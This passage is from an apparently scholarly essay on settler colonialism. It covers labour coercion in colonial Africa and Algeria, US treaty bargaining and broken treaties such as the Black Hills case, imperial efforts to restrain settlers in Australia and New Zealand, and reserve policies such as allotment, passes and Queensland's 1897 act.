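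Clarke (1976) found this refutation of Barber convincing but thought Arrighi had not criticized the two-sector theory itself thoroughly enough. Fibaek and Green (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Labour Control and the Establishment of Profitable Settler Agriculture in Colonial Kenya*. After comparing settlers' profits with taxation and the development of African farming, they dispute the view that land and tax policies created an impoverished class of wage workers. They argue that settlers' profits rose between 1920 and 1945 because settlers switched to more valuable crops and because tighter limits on Africans' movement reduced wages and the cost of finding and retraining workers. They expect that similar controls had similar effects in South Africa and Zimbabwe.

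If they are right, passes mattered more than taxes or land seizure. That would change Arrighi's account of how employers got cheap labor, but it would not mean the labor market was free. Migration also complicates his account. By the mid-1950s, migrants made up more than half the workforce on Southern Rhodesia's European tobacco farms. Taking land from local farmers cannot explain why people came from other colonies, although it may explain why settlers had such profitable farms that could employ them.

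### Why some settler farms failed

To find out what made settler farming succeed, Frankema and colleagues compared three pairs of colonies between about 1900 and 1960. In each pair, Africans and Europeans grew the same export crop. They chose coffee, tobacco and cocoa because all three can do well on both small family farms and large estates. They counted settler farming as a success if it kept growing over the long term, in output or in the number of farmers and the land or labor they used.

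Coffee exports from Kenya and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) each reached nearly 20,000 tonnes in the mid-1930s, but settlers grew most of Kenya's coffee and Africans most of Tanganyika's. Britain had taken over Tanganyika from Germany under a League of Nations mandate that required it to protect Africans from land loss and forced labor. African farmers there were already ahead of settlers in the 1920s. Kenya's settlers lost influence when the Great Depression hit their farms and the government's customs revenue fell by about a third. In 1935 the government began to let a few Africans grow coffee, and by the 1950s Africans were producing more than settlers. The settlers' earlier lead therefore did not depend on European skill.

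In Southern Rhodesia, European tobacco farming expanded throughout the period with the government's help. In Nyasaland, the government created no reserves and sometimes opposed settlers' attempts to exploit local workers. The number of settler farmers there fell from 399 in 1921 to 171 in 1945, and Africans took over most of the tobacco growing.

The third pair was the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Ivory Coast, both of which grew cocoa. African farmers in the Gold Coast were so successful that British planters could not compete, and the government stopped encouraging European settlement. In Ivory Coast, the French administration favored a small group of European planters, who had priority over African farmers for labor. It also required every man to work twelve days a year on colonial projects. The planters still complained that they could not get enough workers. After the government abolished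 forced labor in 1946 and began supporting African farmers, cocoa production grew rapidly.

Frankema and colleagues conclude that settlers succeeded only where governments helped them control land and, above all, labor. The coffee case supports this best. The tobacco case is less clear because Nyasaland's farmers might have failed even with plenty of cheap workers. Most had little farming experience, and in the 1930s they paid seven times as much as Southern Rhodesia's farmers to ship tobacco to the coast. Ivory Coast's planters failed despite the state's help, so coercion was probably necessary for most settler farming but not enough to make it profitable.

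The Gold Coast also shows that Africans could keep their land without working for settlers. Trade taxes supplied about three-quarters of the government's budget in the 1920s, much of it from cocoa farmers' exports. Like Gordon's government in Fiji, the government had more to lose by displacing these farmers than by leaving them alone.

Land was plentiful and labor scarce, as in Domar's theory, and the cocoa farmers at first relied heavily on slaves. British officials had used the abolition of slavery to justify colonial rule, but they waited twelve years to ban the buying of slaves, partly because they feared damaging the cocoa boom.

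### How Algeria's conquerors came to rely on Algerian workers

France captured Algiers in 1830 and spent decades conquering the rest of Algeria. *Colonisation, indépendance et développement humain en Algérie* quotes a passage recalling that some French writers predicted, or even hoped, that Algeria's people would disappear. Others wanted to drive them onto marginal land. *The Means of Domination, 1830–1944* (McDougall, 2017) reports that General Eugène Cavaignac, who later governed the colony, thought war was necessary "to contain and subdue" the Arabs, but not to destroy them or drive them out.

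The war was still extremely destructive. In an interview with RetroNews (2025), the historian Alain Ruscio estimated that 400,000 to 500,000 Algerians died between 1830 and 1852, at least a tenth of the population. Most were civilians. French troops raided villages and took their food and livestock, and Ruscio thinks the hunger and disease that followed killed far more people than combat. In June 1845, soldiers used smoke to suffocate hundreds of people in the Dahra caves. Ruscio rejects the word genocide for the conquest, but a chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide* is titled *The Genocidal French Conquest of Algeria, 1830–1847*.

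A famine in 1867–68 killed hundreds of thousands more. Historians who think Algeria had about 3 million people in 1830 estimate that the famine killed at most 500,000, and they mainly blame the climate. Those who think it had at least 4 million estimate 800,000 to a million deaths and put more of the blame on colonization, which had taken farmers' land and weakened the customs that helped communities through bad harvests.

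In *Stature, nutritional availabilities and population censuses in 19th-century Algeria*, Heyberger tests these estimates against the heights of Algerian soldiers in the French army. The lower estimate implies that the population grew so quickly after 1872 that grain per person fell by 31 percent between 1876 and 1886. Men born in those years should then have been poorly fed as children and short as adults. But soldiers born in the 1870s were about 1.9 centimeters taller than those born in the 1840s, and those born from 1880 on were about 2.6 centimeters taller. Heyberger concludes that at least 4.2 million people lived in Algeria in 1830.

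The heights are good evidence against very rapid population growth after 1872, but weaker evidence for an exact population forty years earlier. Even with the higher population estimate, the correlation between height and available food is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

France meanwhile took land through a long series of laws. It claimed the property of the former Ottoman government, religious endowments, and uncultivated or untitled land in areas it had chosen for settlement. After an uprising in 1871, it confiscated another 446,406 hectares. Laws of 1873 and 1887 put land sales to Europeans under French law and let buyers force the sale of land that Algerian families owned jointly. In one district, officials left peasant families 15 hectares each, less than half of it fit for crops, and a French officer noted that everyone recognized this was not enough. By the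 First World War, Algerians had lost the ownership or use of almost 11.6 million hectares, including forests. Europeans privately owned 2.3 million of these.

France had planned to fill the Algerian countryside with small European farmers, but few came. Of the 109,400 Europeans in the colony in 1846, only 16,422 worked in agriculture. From the 1860s companies bought large estates, and in the wheat country near Sétif they replaced small settlers with Algerians. These Algerians often worked for low wages or as tenants on land that had been their own. Settler writers complained that replacing settlers was against the national interest. In 1934 European farm workers earned 15 to 24 francs a day, while Algerians earned 6 to 14 for similar work.

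By the 1880s, Algerians no longer seemed likely to disappear. According to McDougall, the Europeans in the colony did not mind this, mainly because its economy had come to rely heavily on Algerian labor. This reliance explains why settlers accepted the Algerians' survival, but not how they survived. It also arose partly because few Europeans wanted to farm. If settlers had come in the numbers that went to the United States, employers might have had less use for Algerians. The need for labor also came too late to protect the Algerians who died in the conquest.

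The rural Algerian population grew steadily after the 1880s. Kenya's reserves were too small for their rapidly growing population by the 1930s, and most of Southern Rhodesia's were overcrowded. Employers' need for workers cannot explain all of this growth, since Africans were less vulnerable than indigenous Americans to European diseases. But that need gave colonial governments a reason not to drive Africans away. It also gave them a reason to keep Africans short of land, because those with enough land could refuse to work for settlers. The settlers' dependence therefore helped preserve the African population but made Africans more likely to lose their land and their freedom to move.

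Settlers' dependence on African labor did not guarantee any particular worker enough to eat. In 1937 an administrator at Souk Ahras, in eastern Algeria, reported that the settlers' farms were producing more than they could sell while the whole local population was underfed. Labor was plentiful, he wrote, but that could "hardly justify famine wages."

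## Why did treaties and imperial governments fail to restrain settlers?

In most of North America, Australia and New Zealand, settlers could prosper without native workers, so native peoples could not rely on their usefulness for protection. Some had treaties that guaranteed their land, and others lived under an overseas government that had ordered its settlers to leave them alone. The United States alone ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. These protections usually failed once settlers were strong enough to ignore them.

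### Why the stronger side signed treaties

Treaty-making began when the newcomers were not clearly stronger. King Philip's War, in the 1670s, damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1763, during Pontiac's War, Native nations around the Great Lakes took most of the British forts in the region and killed or captured about 2,000 colonists.

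Even after independence, the United States at first found it cheaper to buy Native land than to fight for it. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that the government took land by whatever method cost least, and would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper.

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modeled the choice between fighting and bargaining. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Settlers and a Native nation both claim a territory worth 100 to either of them. If they fight, the settlers win all of it with probability p, and both sides bear the costs of the war. A treaty that leaves the nation land worth x is better for both sides than fighting if

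100(1 − p) − nation's war costs ≤ x ≤ 100(1 − p) + settlers' war costs.

Suppose settlers and an Indigenous nation dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each side 20. If the odds are even, both sides do better with any treaty that leaves the nation between 30 and 70 than with a war. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 percent, that range falls to between 0 and 30. Both sides still gain by avoiding war, but the nation gets much less, so a peaceful purchase doesn't show that the price was fair.

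The range of possible terms was wide, and American negotiators used bluffs, threats, fraud and bribes to get the best ones. Andrew Jackson thought bribes had to be secret so that the chiefs who took them would not lose their influence. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from Native nations. Kades argues that this kept prices low because settlers could not bid against one another. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) likewise concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for Native land.

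Kades therefore rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) goes further and treats coercion as a form of violence even where no one fought. The model can accommodate this criticism, since the threat of war sets the price. But counting every signed treaty as a trade makes the process look far more voluntary than it was.

### Why battles replaced treaties

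If both sides do better by bargaining, why did they fight more as time went on? In every decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles against them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles became much more frequent and treaty-making ended.

Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is the standing army. Early settlers who wanted Native land often had to fight for it themselves or call out the local militia. After the Mexican War of 1846–48, they could increasingly rely on professional soldiers funded by taxpayers across the country. If taxpayers cover three-quarters of the settlers' war costs in the example, those costs fall from 20 to 5. At a 90 percent chance of victory, the most that settlers would leave the Native nation falls from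 30 to 15.

Army officers also had a career interest in war. In a passage that the Independent Institute quotes, Anderson and McChesney describe professional soldiers as a class "whose personal welfare increases with warfare." The Mises Institute's *The Standing Army* reports their estimates that the army's growth in the Mexican War added almost 12 battles a year and its growth around the Civil War added about 25, after allowing for changes in population and newly settled land.

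The army probably did make war more likely, but the evidence cannot isolate its effect. The Mexican War also brought the United States into conflict with the Apache and other peoples of the Southwest, and the discovery of gold in California followed almost at once. In 1862, during the Civil War, Congress chartered a railroad to the Pacific across land that Native nations still owned, and promised to extinguish their titles "as rapidly as may be." The army shrank for a decade after 1867, yet the wars on the Plains continued.

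Even at a cost of 5, the settlers would have done better with a treaty than with war, so the low cost of war also does not explain why the two sides failed to agree. Anderson and McChesney point to other obstacles. Each side could misjudge the other's strength, and on the Plains many bands moved with the herds and had no leader who could commit all of them to an agreement.

Counting battles also misses much of the violence, such as the raids by militias and vigilantes in California. Kades calls massacres rare and cites a 1973 estimate that whites killed 5,172 Native people in the whole conquest, but Madley later estimated a higher number for California alone. The government removed the Cherokee under a treaty during the supposedly peaceful decades before 1840.

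### How the terms hardened

The texts of the treaties are better evidence of what happened in those decades. In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling analyzed almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911. They included treaties the Senate had rejected, as well as the laws and presidential orders that replaced treaties after 1871.

Spirling used a computer to measure how similar the documents were by comparing the short strings of letters they shared. This method preserves some information about word order that a word count would lose. The program then found the main dimension along which the documents differed, which ran from conciliatory language to harsh conditions imposed on the nations that signed. Spirling checked this interpretation against treaties that historians already knew well.

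The terms of US treaties with Native nations became much harsher on average in the 1820s. They changed little after 1871, when Congress ended treaty-making and the House of Representatives gained a say over agreements that only the president and the Senate had handled before. In the summary *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014), Spirling concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, the rules for negotiating make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

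The timing fits this explanation, since Native nations lost their British allies after the War of 1812. It also fits the bargaining model, in which terms get worse as soon as the balance of power changes, whether or not anyone fights. But many early treaties made peace or fixed a boundary, while later ones mostly transferred land, so the change in language may partly reflect their different purposes. The English texts also do not show what Native signers had been told, or whether the government delivered what it promised.

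### Gold in the Black Hills

The Sioux were strong enough in 1868 to get unusually good terms. Led by Red Cloud, they had fought the army in the Powder River country to keep settlers off land that an earlier treaty had recognized as theirs. In the Fort Laramie Treaty, the United States set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, which included the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use" and agreed to keep outsiders away. The Sioux gave up their claims to live elsewhere and agreed not to oppose railroads outside the reservation. No later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it. This clause should have prevented a minority from selling the land, as a few Cherokees had done in 1835.

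The U.S. Supreme Court recounted what happened next in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led almost 1,000 soldiers and teamsters into the Black Hills and confirmed that the hills contained gold. General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to keep prospectors out, but he also announced that he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. A government commission offered the Sioux $6 million to buy the hills or $400,000 a year to rent them. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million.

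In November 1875 President Ulysses Grant decided that the army would stop resisting the miners, and his officials kept the decision secret. The government then ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation to return by the end of January. The treaty allowed them to hunt there, and the severe winter made it impossible to get back in time. The army attacked those who stayed out. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government food.

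In August 1876, Congress announced that it would pay for no more food for the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills. Only about 10 percent of the adult men signed the resulting agreement, far short of the three-fourths that the 1868 treaty required. Congress made it law anyway in February 1877.

The Sioux could not sue over the loss until Congress passed a special law in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. They tried again before the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to hear such grievances. In 1974 the commission found that the government owed them compensation. The next year the Court of Claims ruled that its 1942 decision blocked the constitutional claim, although it said that American history would probably never offer a more "ripe and rank" case of dishonorable dealing. Congress removed that obstacle in 1978.

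The courts made the government pay for breaking its treaty with the Sioux, but did not make it return the Black Hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest, which came to about $105 million at simple interest. The Sioux refused the money. The draft *Sioux Nation Black Hills Act* (2020) states that they consider the hills inalienable and never gave them up voluntarily. Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the unclaimed money at more than $2 billion.

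### When Congress could ignore the signatures

For much of this period, American courts did not require a fair price for tribal land. The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, like the Sioux treaty, required three-fourths of the adult men to sign any agreement giving up reservation land. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide part of the tribes' reservation in Oklahoma into individual plots and sell about 2 million acres to the government. The local Indian agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 signatures were enough. A later payment roll listed 725 men aged 18 or over, of whom 639 were 21 or over. Even by the smaller count, the agreement was 23 signatures short.

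The tribes said interpreters had misled them. They had expected $2.50 an acre, but the price was about $1. In 1899 a council that reported 571 men present asked Congress not to carry out the agreement. Congress changed some of the agreement's terms without asking the tribes again, attached it to a bill about an Idaho reservation, and passed it in 1900. Settlers could claim the land from August 1901, while the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf was still fighting the law in court.

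The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), holding that the treaty could not limit Congress's authority over tribal land. The Court described this authority as political and beyond the control of the courts, and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, so the missing signatures and alleged fraud did not matter. The Sioux won in 1980 partly because the Court refused to apply that presumption when deciding whether Congress had taken their land without paying for it.

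### Britain's line across America

Some governments tried to hold back their own settlers. King George III issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 during Pontiac's War, after Britain took over France's claims to the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi. It temporarily closed the land west of the mountains to settlement. Only the Crown could buy land from Native nations, and only at a public meeting with them. Chiefs from 24 nations accepted this rule at Niagara in 1764.

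Many colonists had expected to settle or sell that land and regarded the Proclamation as robbery. George Washington was one of them. In 1767 he privately told a surveyor to look for good tracts beyond the line and called the Proclamation a "temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians."

Enforcing the line required forts and soldiers. The British government tried to make the colonists, whose expansion it wanted to restrain, pay for troops in America through the Stamp Act of 1765, but they refused. British taxpayers had little reason to pay either. In 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt, its main post on the upper Ohio, to save money, although settlers were already moving into the area.

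After independence, the new American government had the same problem and far fewer troops. General Josiah Harmar's soldiers evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. Congress again authorized force against squatters in 1807, but the army seldom used it. By then many squatters could vote for the government that was supposed to evict them, an advantage they had not had under the king.

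### Protectors and juries in Australia

The British Parliament returned to the problem after abolishing slavery in most of the empire. From 1835 a Select Committee on Aborigines, led by the antislavery campaigner Thomas Fowell Buxton, heard evidence about the treatment of native peoples from southern Africa to the Pacific. Its 1837 report condemned much of what settlers had done. It recommended that London and its governors keep responsibility for native peoples rather than leave it to colonial legislatures, because the committee reasoned that the better a legislature represented settlers, the less fit it was to protect native peoples from them.

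The committee also advised against frequent treaties. It thought agreements between such unequal parties were more likely to provide excuses for disputes than to secure peace. This left Aboriginal people in Australia with no treaty and little prospect of one. In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres around Port Phillip, the site of Melbourne, for goods and a yearly payment. The governor annulled the deal to defend the Crown's claim to the land. He opened the district to settlers the following year, and its Aboriginal owners received no payment.

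The government did follow the committee's advice to appoint protectors. In 1839 George Augustus Robinson, who had persuaded or forced the survivors in Tasmania to leave for Flinders Island, became chief protector at Port Phillip. He and four assistants were responsible for a district about the size of Great Britain, where squatters were taking up new pasture every month. They could report a killing, but Aboriginal witnesses could not testify because courts considered them unable to swear a Christian oath. In 1843 a Melbourne jury acquitted three men of killing Aboriginal women and a child as they slept. Settlers complained about the cost of the protectorate, and the government abolished it at the end of 1849.

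The Myall Creek trials show how much it took to convict colonists of frontier killings. In June 1838 a party of stockmen tied up and killed at least 28 Aboriginal people, mostly women, children and old men, at a cattle station in northern New South Wales, then burned the bodies. The station's manager reported the crime, and a hutkeeper who had seen the victims led away was willing to testify. Governor George Gipps, newly arrived from Britain, insisted on a prosecution.

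Landowners paid for the defense of the eleven men the police had arrested. A jury acquitted them all in less than half an hour. The attorney general, John Plunkett, then charged seven of them with killing one of the children, and a different jury found them guilty. They were hanged in December. The other four went free because the main witness against them was an Aboriginal man who could not give evidence.

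The verdict proved that a determined governor could punish settlers for murder, but it did not make the frontier much safer. Killers elsewhere became more secretive. It is impossible to know how much the killing changed, because the hangings gave everyone involved a strong reason to hide it. Gipps could not expect many more convictions from juries of colonists, and he depended on rural magistrates who often owned sheep and cattle themselves.

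London then gave up much of the authority it had failed to use effectively. Most of the Australian colonies gained self-government in the 1850s, and Queensland's new parliament paid for the Native Police. When Western Australia became self-governing in 1890, Britain tried to keep a safeguard by leaving Aboriginal affairs under a board that answered to the governor and received a guaranteed share of the colony's revenue. The colonists objected to the expense and considered the arrangement an insult, and in 1897 London let them abolish it.

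### Why Waitangi was different, and for how long

New Zealand had a treaty, and the British government had promised to protect native people. The Māori were also hard to defeat. In 1840 there were perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans, and many Māori had acquired muskets through decades of trade and war. Captain William Hobson arrived with a handful of officials and police, so he could not have taken the country by force. The British government wanted legal control over British settlers and companies that were already claiming large areas.

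More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, nearly all of them on copies in Māori. The English version said they ceded sovereignty to the Crown, while the Māori version gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and left the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their land and treasures. Both versions guaranteed Māori their land, and the English one gave the Crown the sole right to buy it. As in the United States, this rule protected sellers from private swindlers and the government from competing buyers.

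For some years Māori strength helped to enforce the guarantee. At Ōhaeawai in 1845, warriors behind trenches and a timber palisade beat back a British assault. In 1860 Māori still owned roughly 80 percent of the land in the North Island, where most of them lived. The Crown acquired land more easily in the South Island, where Ngāi Tahu were relatively few. In 1848 it paid them £2,000 for a block that covered much of the island and failed to set aside the reserves it had promised.

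Settlers had their own parliament from 1854, and by 1858 they slightly outnumbered Māori. In 1860 the governor tried to complete the purchase of land at Waitara, on the west coast, from a minor chief, although the senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, refused to sell. This led to war. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the center of a movement that had chosen a Māori king and opposed further land sales. The settlers' parliament then passed a law under which the government confiscated more than a million hectares, some of it from people who had not fought.

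Britain supplied most of the soldiers for the invasion, and their commander, Duncan Cameron, came to believe they were fighting to get land for the colonists. Anderson and McChesney's argument about who pays for war fits this case well. Britain soon began to bring its regiments home, and the colony fought smaller campaigns once it had to pay for them itself. The king's followers kept the government out of a large area south of the Waikato until the early 1880s.

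The courts gave Māori little help at the time. In 1877 the chief justice called the treaty a "simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because he thought Māori had been too primitive to make such a transfer. Māori owned only about 40 percent of the North Island by 1890. They had lost much of the rest through sales that the colony's Native Land Court made easier by converting shared ownership into individual titles.

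### What restraint achieved

Despite these failures, restraint sometimes helped native peoples. Two decades of treaty relations gave Māori time to build farms, mills and political alliances before the main invasion. Gordon's rules in Fiji also protected some native communities, as did Spain's New Laws and royal courts, partly because those governments needed the chiefs' cooperation or native tribute. Officials in Australia had no comparable stake in Aboriginal survival.

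Written promises could also become useful long after the government had broken them. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice Marshall interpreted a treaty as the Cherokees would have understood it, because the Cherokees could not read the English text. *Indian Canon Originalism* traces the modern rule for interpreting Native treaties to that ruling. In 2020 the Supreme Court relied on nineteenth-century treaties in holding that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. Canadian courts still cite the Proclamation of 1763.

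Such victories came late and usually brought money or limited authority instead of the land itself. Jones (2018) notes that the politicians who created the Indian Claims Commission wanted to end the tribes' separate legal status, but considers the commission a modest, symbolic step toward keeping federal promises. Native nations could use it only because they had survived as nations and had a document to bring to court. Aboriginal Australians, whose rights the law had treated as nonexistent, did not get a comparable opportunity until 1992.

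### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Treaties and imperial safeguards shared a weakness known as a commitment problem: a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose that in the bargaining example a nation keeps land worth 50 when each side is equally likely to win a war. If the settlers' chance of winning later rises to 90 percent, they would rather fight than leave the nation more than 30. Even if both sides signed the treaty sincerely, the settlers now gain by breaking it.

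This can cause a war even when neither side misjudges the other. A nation that fights at even odds can expect land worth 50 minus war costs of 20, or 30. If it instead signs a treaty it expects to hold only briefly, it may end up with less than 30. Its leaders could then reasonably decide to fight while they still can, although a lasting treaty would be better for both sides.

Native leaders understood the danger and tried to make promises harder to break. The Sioux had their three-fourths clause, but it restrained only those who respected it. A governor's promise was no more secure, because London could recall him or hand his powers to the settlers' own parliament, and his budget could be cut. As more immigrants arrived, the promise became harder to keep and more people wanted to break it.

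American officials sometimes admitted openly that they could not keep settlers off Native land. In 1851 federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with more than 100 Native nations in California. The nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and were to keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the promised reservations contained gold, and that as soon as it became profitable to dig there, white miners would come and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders."

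## How did displaced peoples survive on reserves?

By 1900 few settlers in the United States, Canada or southern Australia needed native labor, and native peoples could no longer defend themselves by war. Settler governments had broken many of the treaties that created reserves. Yet hundreds of native communities still existed, most on a small part of their former land.

### Why governments stopped short of destruction

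Displaced peoples survived on reserves partly because they lived on land that no settler wanted, so killing them or moving them again would have cost more than it brought in. This helps explain why killing usually declined after the frontier had passed. It also implies that people on a reserve are safe only until someone wants the land.

Governments also paid for the survivors' food, clothing and teachers. Officials often argued that feeding people was cheaper than fighting them, as Spain had found with the Chichimecas. In the United States, Congress also provided these things in exchange for land and under treaties, as C. Matthew Snipp explains in *American Indians*, a chapter of a collection of historical statistics. Corruption was widespread, so people did not always receive what Congress had paid for. Officials could also withhold rations from anyone who disobeyed.

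Many officials expected the expense to end. According to Snipp, late nineteenth-century anthropologists were convinced that American Indians would die out, and the federal government paid for much of their work recording Indian cultures before that happened. Missionaries and reformers pressed for protection, but many thought Indians could survive only by becoming Christian farmers like their white neighbors. Both groups expected separate native communities to disappear, which is what Wolfe meant by elimination.

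Native resistance also made it more expensive to take everything. Christian Dippel's *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2011) models a government deciding whether to give two bands one reservation or two. Their land is worth L, and each reservation takes up a fraction γ of it. Combining the bands leaves settlers with land worth an extra γL, which the government weighs against the cost of overcoming the bands' resistance. If the land is worth 100 and each reservation takes a tenth of it, the bands can win separate reservations by making it cost the government at least 10 to combine them. If a gold discovery doubles the land's value, the bands have to raise that cost to at least 20.

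Dippel cites the historian Veronica Velarde Tiller, herself a Jicarilla Apache, who suggests that the Jicarilla got their own reservation because they resisted more than other Apache bands.

### How allotment broke up American reservations

On an American reservation, a federal agent distributed rations and supervised farming and schools. The tribe usually held the land in common until the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide it into private plots. Each head of household at first received 160 acres. The government kept legal title to the plot for 25 years, during which the family could not sell it. The government opened the leftover land to settlers as "surplus." The act did not require the consent of tribes or their members, as the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *History of Indian Land Consolidation* acknowledges.

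Eastern reformers were the main designers of the act, but it also suited western settlers who wanted land, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Dawes General Allotment Act*. Native nations held 138 million acres in 1887. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* reports that they had 48 million left by 1934, when Congress ended allotment, while other accounts give 52 million. Most of the loss was surplus land, but families also lost many of their plots after the 25 years ended. The Native Governance Center's *Legacies of Allotment and Indigenous Resistance* adds that officials often classified the most productive land as surplus and left families with parcels unsuitable for small farms.

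Allotment therefore supports the bleaker half of the cost explanation. The reservations had been safe from settlers mainly while settlers had better land to take elsewhere. Reformers may have believed they were helping by trying to create Native farmers, but their plan was much more effective at giving settlers land.

Allotment also seems to have raised death rates among children and adults. In *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy on American Indian Mortality*, Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024) used the 1900 and 1910 censuses to compare households and tribes that went through allotment at different times. They estimated an increase of between almost 20 percent and a third. The government did not choose the order of allotment at random, so some of the difference may reflect conditions that already existed, such as how many settlers lived nearby.

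Not all reservations were poor in 1912. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The decline in Native American wealth* (2024) found that wealth per person that year ranged from $90 in the poorest administrative district to more than $600,000 in the richest, in 2019 dollars. Average wealth per person fell by almost half over the next fifteen years.

### Passes and schools in Canada

In 1885, Métis (a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) and some Cree fought the Canadian government in the North-West Rebellion. Hayter Reed, a senior official in Indian Affairs, then proposed that no "rebel" Indian should leave a reserve without a signed pass. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald wanted loyal bands to carry passes too, although he noted that the government could not punish anyone for leaving. Barron shows in *The Indian Pass System in the Canadian West, 1882–1935* that Reed had started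 the system before Macdonald approved it. Reed admitted that the system was "hardly supportable by any legal enactment," and it broke treaty promises of free movement.

Passes were supposed to reassure prospective settlers and to keep people at work on reserve farms, away from towns and ceremonies. When police caught people without a pass, they sent them back or charged them with trespassing or vagrancy. Agents could also stop the rations of people who left without a pass.

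Many people left anyway. Some slipped away, and others correctly told the police that officers had no right to stop them. In 1892 judges and government lawyers advised the police that the system was illegal, and the next year the police commissioner ended the practice of sending people back without legal grounds. His officers worried about what would happen if someone resisted an unlawful arrest. Reed conceded that agents often had to give passes to people who would have left without them, in order to preserve "an appearance at least of control." One group of Cree later got a 75-day pass to visit the Blackfoot during Sun Dance season, although officials had been trying to suppress that ceremony.

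Even laws that Parliament had passed were hard to enforce. In 1902 a court gave several men on Poor Man's Reserve suspended sentences for dancing illegally. They cornered the local agent after the trial, and the next day he told them they could dance as much as they wanted, as long as they gave away no property and the farm instructor was there.

Barron concludes that passes never became the instrument of repression that officials had intended. His evidence comes mostly from letters by officials, who were more likely to write about people who defied an agent than about people who stayed home for fear of losing their food. But the police order of 1893 is hard to explain unless defiance was common.

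The government had more success in controlling children. It paid for residential schools, mostly run by churches, to separate Indigenous children from their families, weaken their ties to their own cultures and teach them the majority culture, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada (2015). About 150,000 children attended the schools over more than a century, and more than 3,000 are known to have died. Barron found that officials also used passes to limit parents' visits. Parents sometimes took their children home without permission, so officials told agents to let parents visit only once every three months unless a child was ill.

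### Queensland's power over families and wages

Queensland's parliament, which had paid the Native Police to kill Aboriginal people, passed *The Aboriginals Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act* in 1897. The act let a minister send Aboriginal people to a reserve, keep them there or move them to another, all without a trial. Once the government issued regulations, officials called protectors could jail people for up to two weeks for offenses such as "gross insubordination". The government could also make rules about the custody of Aboriginal children, put the children to work as apprentices and ban customs it considered harmful.

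The act exempted Aboriginal people who had a lawful job from removal to a reserve, but the exemption ended if a protector canceled the permit for that job. This fits the labor theory well, because employers could keep the workers they wanted and the state could remove the rest.

An amending act of 1901 extended these powers to marriage and money. An Aboriginal woman now needed a protector's written permission to marry a non-Aboriginal man. A protector could order employers to pay Aboriginal workers' wages to him or a police officer, who was supposed to spend the money for the worker's benefit and keep accounts. The minimum wage on land was five shillings a month. In Brisbane, young women working as servants complained about Mary Frew, the official in charge of them. An inquiry found that she had misused Aboriginal workers' money, and she resigned in 1905, according to Find & Connect's *Aboriginals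 Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act 1897*.

Confinement increased long after the fighting had ended. Bottoms reports in *Under the Act* that missions and reserves held 13 to 14 percent of Indigenous Queenslanders in 1914 and nearly half by the end of the 1930s. Willie Thaiday, whom the government moved from the Torres Strait to Palm Island in 1932, later wrote that a law meant to protect workers had ended with rules "fitting for prisons." The law that replaced it in 1939 allowed officials to make people work 32 hours a week without pay. In 1957 Thaiday helped lead a strike on Palm Island, and the government exiled the leaders and their families to other settlements.

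In Cherbourg Memory's *The Queensland Aboriginal Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act*, the Aboriginal community at Cherbourg, a former reserve, says the 1897 act "sealed in law the dispossession of our people."

### How far populations recovered

The U.S. census of 1900 counted 237,196 American Indians, the lowest figure on record, according to ICT's *How to Make the Census Count for Natives*. The 2000 census counted 2.5 million people who gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 4.1 million including those who also chose another, which no earlier census had allowed. The modern definition also covers people descended from the original peoples of Central and South America, so the 1900 and 2000 counts do not measure the same population.

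Canada's count of Indigenous people fell to about 105,000 in 1911. In 2021 the count was 1.8 million, but that included more than 600,000 Métis, whom earlier censuses had recorded inconsistently.

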